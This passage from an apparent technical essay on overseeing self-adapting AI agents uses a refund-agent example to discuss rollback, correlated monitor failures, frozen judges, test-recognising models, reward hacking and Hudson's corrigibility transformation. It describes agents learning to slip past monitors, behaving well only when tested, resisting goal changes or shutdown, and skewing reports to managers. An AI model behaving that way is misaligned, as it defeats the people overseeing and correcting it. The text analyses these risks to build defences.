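None of the repairs reversed half of the damage, but all were low-effort first attempts, and longer training or better instructions might do more. Rolling back the bug-fixing agent would have worked better, but it would also have erased whatever the agent had learned about fixing bugs from its saved strategies. Safety retraining also updates the weights, so it should go through the same acceptance checks as any other update.

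### What restoring files can't undo

Rollback changes what an agent will do next, but it can't take back payments or messages the agent has already sent. For a robot, Wei and colleagues list worn parts and injuries among the things software can't reverse. In a hospital, if a program's error delays a treatment until it would no longer work, correcting the program can't undo the delay.

Restoring one agent's files doesn't fix other agents' copies either. Suppose several shops share a library of skills, and the faulty refund rule spreads to 20 agents before anyone notices. Wei and colleagues recommend identifying everyone who uses the faulty version, withdrawing it, and repairing the work that depended on it. A list of downloads would help find exact copies, but it would miss an agent that had read the rule and saved it in its own words, or one that had learned the habit by watching another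 agent's conversations.

The only way to limit such damage is to act before the update takes effect. The shop could try each new rule on a small share of conversations, keep it out of the shared library during the trial, and have the payment service stop the trial once refunds under the rule reach 500 dollars. A bad rule could then cost the shop at most 500 dollars in refunds before a person reviewed it, even if no customer paid the money back.

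## Assumptions that adaptation can break

The 500-dollar limit on a trial holds whatever the new rule contains, because a separate payment service enforces it. Most other protections depend on assumptions that the agent's own learning can break, such as that its past behaviour predicts its future behaviour well. If one of these assumptions fails, several protections can fail at once, and adding more that rely on the same assumption won't help much.

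### Two agents with the same record

Suppose two versions of the refund agent, A and B, give identical replies in the same 3,000 conversations. Version A always follows the shop's policy. Version B follows it unless a customer threatens to post a bad review, which no customer has done yet. By Bayes's rule,

$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{record})}{P(B \mid \text{record})} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(\text{record} \mid A)}{P(\text{record} \mid B)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)},$$

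because both versions were certain to produce this record. The shop's odds between the two are the same as before it read any conversations, and more conversations without such a threat won't change them. Runtime monitors, estimated error rates, betting tests and admission gates all work from records like this one, so they all have this blind spot.

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves a related result for agents that can detect signs of being tested. Under stated assumptions, passing a finite set of tests shows only that an agent belongs to a group whose members all behave well in those tests but may behave differently elsewhere. Santos-Grueiro still considers tests useful for finding specific failures and showing how well an agent complies under the conditions tested. Narrowing the group further would require evidence beyond the agent's inputs and outputs,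 such as evidence about what happens inside the model.

Sometimes a fuller record is enough. Many gates use only a summary of what an agent did, and two very different updates can have the same summary. *DoppelVet* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a simple grid game in which an agent has to reach a destination without disturbing sushi on a conveyor belt. Four updates earned the same 50 points in the same five steps, but two had a safety score of 50 and two had a score of zero. A gate that uses only points and steps must accept all four or reject all four, whatever its threshold. The researchers found such pairs in four of the six games they tested.

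The software looks for a second update that has the same summary as the proposed one but visibly different behaviour. It runs both from the same starting state and uses a language model to judge whether the proposed one is riskier, once in each order. If it can't find a suitable second update, it leaves the agent unchanged. Over ten rounds of self-updating in the grid games, this procedure reduced the share of runs that became less safe at any point from 30.39% to 0.43%.

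The improvement was much smaller in customer service, where Duan and colleagues used the software to choose between pairs of memories. The agent broke the rules in 34 of 176 conversations, compared with 40 when they used the original check to choose. In the 24 cases where the choice of memory affected whether the agent broke a rule, the software picked the safer memory 16 times. Choosing at random would do at least that well about 8% of the time. The method also can't distinguish versions A and B of the refund agent unless somebody thinks to include a threat of a bad review in the replay.

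Any promise about future behaviour therefore depends on assumptions as well as a record of past behaviour. If the agent doesn't change and future conversations resemble past ones, 3,000 conversations without a bad refund give the shop 95% confidence that the rate of bad refunds is below 0.1%, since $0.999^{3000} \approx 0.05$. An adapting agent is designed to change, so the first assumption fails. The agent can also undermine the second, because customers who hear that it is generous may bring it weaker claims.

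The best reply is to make an assumption about how the agent can change and enforce it, for example by limiting the agent to ten approved templates. If the agent writes its own lessons, the shop can still rely on the payment limit.

### When the agent and its monitor fail together

A second check is worth much less if it fails on the same cases as the first. Bhardwaj and colleagues measured this overlap in an experiment with 18,000 missions, short tasks such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit. In each mission, one agent passed its work to another, and ordinary code scored both agents. The first agent always ran on Mistral Small 24B. The second ran on one of three models, for 6,000 missions each: the same model, a smaller model from the same company, or a model from a different company.

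When both agents ran on the same model, at least one failed in 2,418 missions, and both failed in 2,177 of those, or 90%. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed in about 880 missions.

Suppose the refund agent and its monitor each fail in 5% of conversations, and let $x$ be the share in which both fail. At least one of them fails in $0.05 + 0.05 - x$ of conversations. With an overlap of 90%,

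$$\frac{x}{0.10 - x} = 0.9, \qquad x = \frac{0.09}{1.9} \approx 0.047.$$

If the failures were independent, $x$ would be $0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.0025$. Over 10,000 conversations, the agent would make 500 mistakes. A monitor that failed independently of the agent would miss about 25 of them, but a monitor with this much overlap would miss about 474.

This calculation takes an overlap measured at failure rates of nearly 40% and applies it to components that fail much less often, but the overlap depends on the failure rates. The odds ratio, which is less sensitive to them, is the odds that the second agent fails when the first has failed, divided by the odds that it fails when the first has succeeded. For two copies of the same model, it was about 784. The table shows how often both components would fail if each failed 5% of the time and either the overlap or the odds ratio stayed the same.

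| Second agent's model | Measured overlap | Joint failure, same overlap | Joint failure, same odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 90% | 4.7% | 4.3% |
| Different model, same company | 74% | 4.2% | 3.4% |
| Different model, different company | 79% | 4.4% | 3.3% |

Every figure in the last two columns is at least 13 times the 0.25% expected if the two agents failed independently. Changing the model clearly weakened the link between their failures, but changing the company as well had no consistent effect. The overlap was lowest with the smaller model from the same company, mainly because that model often failed alone.

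The 90% figure doesn't measure the share of mistakes a real monitor would miss, because neither agent was judging the other, and the first agent's mistakes could have caused some of the second's. In a separate test without a handoff, two copies of the same model still had an overlap of 83% to 85%. The models were also fairly small. The experiment is strong evidence against multiplying failure rates as if they were independent, but weaker evidence about how large the joint rate would be for another pair of models doing different jobs.

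Other studies disagree about whether buying the monitor from another company helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer made more similar errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, so upgrading both the agent and the monitor could make them share more mistakes.

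A larger panel of judges doesn't solve the problem either. In up to 28% of the comparisons in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, counting each judge's vote as independent evidence made one system look significantly better than another, but a test that allowed for shared errors found no significant difference. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) adds that a panel can't by itself correct an error that all its members make.

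A monitor that works differently from the agent is a better answer. If a program only compares two dates, a customer's story about a late parcel won't change its result. *FormalJudge* (2026) applies this idea to more complicated tasks. It uses a language model to break the user's intention into small constraints and extract facts from the agent's record, then checks the constraints formally. It did 16.6% better on average than language models acting as judges. Most of its remaining errors came from the steps that used a language model, so it could correctly verify a rule that wasn't what the user meant.

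The shop should also test its monitor on mistakes the agent has made. Staff who invent bad refunds for the test will probably choose obvious ones, which the monitor may catch even if it misses most of the bad refunds the agent issues.

### When the agent learns from the monitor

Even a monitor that starts out independent can lose its value if its verdicts affect what the agent learns. Suppose the refund agent has two ways of giving an undeserved refund. It can pay the refund directly, which the monitor catches 99% of the time, or it can first record a false carrier delay, which the monitor catches only 10% of the time. At first, the agent invents a delay in 5% of these cases. It saves the attempts that the monitor misses, and in the next round it uses each method in proportion to the number of saved attempts that used it.

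| Round | Bad refunds with an invented delay | Bad refunds caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 95% |
| 2 | 83% | 26% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 10% |

The monitor is the same in round 3 as in round 1, and the agent never had to plan to deceive it, because saving whatever worked was enough. The same can happen with a shield, a drift score or an admission gate if the agent learns from the results.

Something similar happened when researchers used the automatic checker from *Gaia2* (2026), a test of AI agents, as a training reward, and the agent learned to exploit a weakness in the checker. Agents can also pick up such shortcuts through memory, as *ANCHOR* (2026) points out, so an agent can learn from a monitor even when its weights aren't being trained.

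Developers can respond by freezing the monitor and making sure the agent never learns from the monitor's scores, which they would store where the agent can't read them and keep out of its memory and reward. However, a frozen monitor can't learn to recognise new kinds of mistakes. In *Verify by Doing* (2026), where an agent and its evaluator improve together, freezing the evaluator lowered the score on one set of automation tasks by 1.6 percentage points. That loss seems acceptable for a monitor that has to stay reliable, although the experiment measured task performance, not safety.

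The monitor's verdicts are hard to keep secret if it can block refunds, because every blocked refund reveals one. The customer may also leave a poor rating, and the agent can learn the verdict indirectly from that. The shop could instead use two monitors, one that blocks payments using simple rules that are hard to fool, and another that silently reviews conversations and reports only to the staff. Even then, if the staff kept retraining the agent until the silent monitor's score improved, they would be selecting for whatever that monitor missed.

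A less strict alternative is to let the agent learn from results that it can't easily fake. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) describes an agent that approved every cycle of its own work while real results stagnated. The researchers moved the evaluation to a separate program that checked whether real results had improved, and the behaviour reversed. The agent reads each rejection before it tries again, so it learns from this evaluator. That may be acceptable when the result is easy to measure, but the shop has no easy way to measure whether a customer deserved a refund.

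### A frozen monitor with changing errors

Freezing a monitor doesn't keep its error rate constant, because the agent can start to produce work that is harder to judge. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) examined this with 35 coding agents that had each tried to fix the same 250 software problems. Three language models judged the fixes, and Li compared their verdicts with the results of automated tests.

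The judges accepted many fixes that had failed the tests. For the median agent, the false acceptance rate ranged from 40% to 66%, depending on the judge. The rate was higher for better agents, and its average correlation with an agent's success rate was 0.82. On comparable tasks, the judges accepted failed fixes from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than from the weaker half. This pattern shows that a judge can become less reliable without changing, even when no agent is trying to exploit it. It doesn't show what happens as one agent adapts, because these were separate public agents that hadn't learned from the judges.

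Engineers often check a frozen judge by rerunning it on the same labelled examples. As Li points out, this can show only that the judge is stable. It does not show what errors the judge makes on the new agent's work.

Measuring the judge's errors on the old agent and correcting for them can even make matters worse. Suppose the old and new refund agents both handle 80% of conversations correctly. With the old agent, the judge accepts 90% of good conversations and 40% of bad ones, so it accepts

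$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.80$$

of them in total. The new agent's mistakes are more convincing, and the judge accepts 50% of them, which raises the total to 0.82. The new agent appears to be two points better, although it isn't better at all. If engineers correct the new score using the old error rates, they get

$$\frac{0.82 - 0.40}{0.90 - 0.40} = 0.84,$$

and the false improvement doubles to four points. With the coding agents, this kind of correction raised the average error in comparisons between versions from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

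Li recommends auditing current work instead, by labelling the results of both versions on the same sample of tasks. The judge can help with this audit, but it saves little labour. With 80 labelled tasks, adding the judges' verdicts narrowed the range of uncertainty by only 5%. The shop would therefore have to keep paying people to read conversations as long as its agent kept changing.

### Tests before an agent has a past

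An adapting agent keeps learning after its last safety training and tests. This weakens every method that starts from a release test, including certified references, approved plans for future changes and the parts of a safety case that engineers complete before release.

Memory makes the problem especially large. If the refund agent has saved 300 lessons, there are 44,850 pairs of lessons that might interact badly. Testing every pair at one minute each would take about a month, and that would still leave nearly 4.5 million groups of three. Other shops that use the same product would have different lessons, so a test of one shop's agent might reveal little about another's.

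Developers could fill a test agent's memory with invented experience, but a realistic history is hard to invent. In a real shop, a lesson saved in March affects the refunds in April, the refunds affect the ratings, and the ratings determine which lessons the agent saves in May. Invented memories could have the right length and subject matter without containing any such chain of effects.

Testing copies of the working agent at regular intervals, with the memory it has built up, would be more informative. Staff should delete each copy afterwards so that the working agent doesn't remember the test. Chen and colleagues similarly call for evidence from a series of changes instead of a single measurement. The main drawback is delay. If a full test takes a week and the agent updates every day, the agent will have changed several times by the time the results arrive.

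Tests can also mislead if the agent behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Santos-Grueiro used ordinary fine-tuning to build a small model that complied perfectly when the prompt openly signalled a test, but not when the prompt signalled it indirectly. Because Santos-Grueiro trained the model to do this, the experiment shows that such behaviour is possible but not how common it is. Test results also would not distinguish a model that does this strategically from one that has learned to comply only on prompts that look like tests.

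This affects research on drift too. In some transcripts, Menon and colleagues saw signs that models had detected that they were being tested. They suggest these models may have followed a user's latest instruction over the system prompt to demonstrate flexibility, which a model in ordinary use would have less reason to do.

An agent with a long memory may recognise tests more easily. If it has dealt with the same customers for months, a sudden series of strangers with no past orders is a strong clue that it is being tested. Replaying real conversations would make the test less obvious. The shop could also compare test results with audits of live work. If staff found 10 bad refunds in 1,000 test conversations and 40 in 1,000 live ones, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance, and the shop should stop relying on the test. This comparison would still miss a rare behaviour that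 hadn't yet appeared in live work.

### When the goal should change

The original goal is sometimes wrong, although everything so far treats movement away from it as a failure. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) gives three main reasons to change an agent's goal: developers may have specified it badly, the agent may have learned it incorrectly, or people may now want something else. With the refund agent, for example, the shop might have rewarded star ratings when it wanted fair decisions, the agent might have learned to pay anyone who mentions a delay, or the shop might extend its return window from 30 to 60 days.

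A limit on drift can block the third kind of change along with harmful ones. Suppose the certified reference refuses 99% of returns between day 31 and day 60, and an agent that follows the new policy pays 99% of them. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is then about 4.5 in each of these conversations. If they make up 2% of the total, the average divergence is

$$0.02 \times 4.5 = 0.09,$$

which is nine times the limit of 0.01 in the earlier example. The gate would reject the corrected agent and keep the one that wrongly refuses customers. A drift score has the same problem if nobody updates the contract or the reference behaviour on which it is based.

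The shop can handle this by applying the limit only to what the agent learns from its own experience. A manager's policy change would instead lead to a new certified reference. This works as long as the agent accepts the change.

Menon and colleagues warn that agents which resist drift may be harder to correct. An agent that loses track of its goal can't pursue a harmful one for long, so unreliability currently provides some protection against deception and manipulation. An agent that holds firmly to its goal removes that protection, and it may hold just as firmly to a goal that its developers want to replace. The two models that kept pursuing profit after their system prompt changed are a mild example. The researchers counted this as drift from the new goal, but it could equally be described as adhering too firmly to the old one.

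The same experiments also suggest that an agent can ignore unauthorised pressure and still accept an authorised instruction. GPT-5.1, which had resisted drift throughout, switched at once when the system prompt changed. However, the models in this simulation had little to gain by resisting the change, so the result may not hold for a more capable agent that expects a change to prevent it from achieving its goal.

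Hudson argues that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to resist having that goal changed, since the goal is less likely to be achieved if the agent stops pursuing it. Simple penalties can backfire. In one example, an agent crossing a grid to reach a target passes a tile that may trigger a request to shut down. It could also take a detour to press a button that prevents such requests. Forbidding the agent to refuse shutdown gives it a reason to press the button, and rewarding it for accepting gives it a reason to go back and trigger the request on purpose.

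Hudson's solution is to allow the agent to refuse updates at no cost, and then reward it for accepting them. Let $Q(a_0)$ be the value, under the original goal, of taking action $a$ and refusing any update. The agent receives this value for taking action $a$ whether it refuses or accepts, plus a small bonus $\delta$ if it accepts:

$$R(a_i) = Q(a_0) + \delta \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{accept}].$$

Suppose reaching the target gives a reward of 10, taking the detour subtracts 1, and the direct route has a 50% chance of a shutdown request. With a bonus of 0.1, the rewards are as follows.

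| Action | Value under original goal | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Go directly, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Press the button, refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Press the button, accept shutdown | 9 | 9.1 |
| Go directly, accept shutdown | 5 | 10.1 |

The agent now does best by going straight to the target and accepting shutdown if someone requests it. It gains nothing from pressing the button, because pressing it carries a penalty of 1 and refusing shutdown would have carried none. The agent also receives the reward when it chooses an action, before it sees the result, and considers only that immediate reward, so it has no reason to protect its goal for the sake of later rewards.

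Hudson proves that, under certain conditions, this method doesn't reduce performance on the original goal before an update arrives. Experiments in grid games and with prompts for language models also produced the intended behaviour. But the method applies only to updates sent through channels developers have designated, so they must secure those channels and ensure that disabling them leaves the agent at least slightly worse off. An agent with no reason to resist updates can also still drift through ordinary learning.

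An agent that accepts every authorised correction can still influence the people who authorise corrections. If the refund agent writes the monthly report on customer satisfaction and mainly mentions customers who were delighted with their refunds, a manager might decide to relax the policy. The change would come through the proper channel and pass a full evaluation against the new policy, even though the agent's drift had caused it. The manager should therefore base the decision on evidence that the agent didn't select, such as the staff's audits and the shop's accounts.
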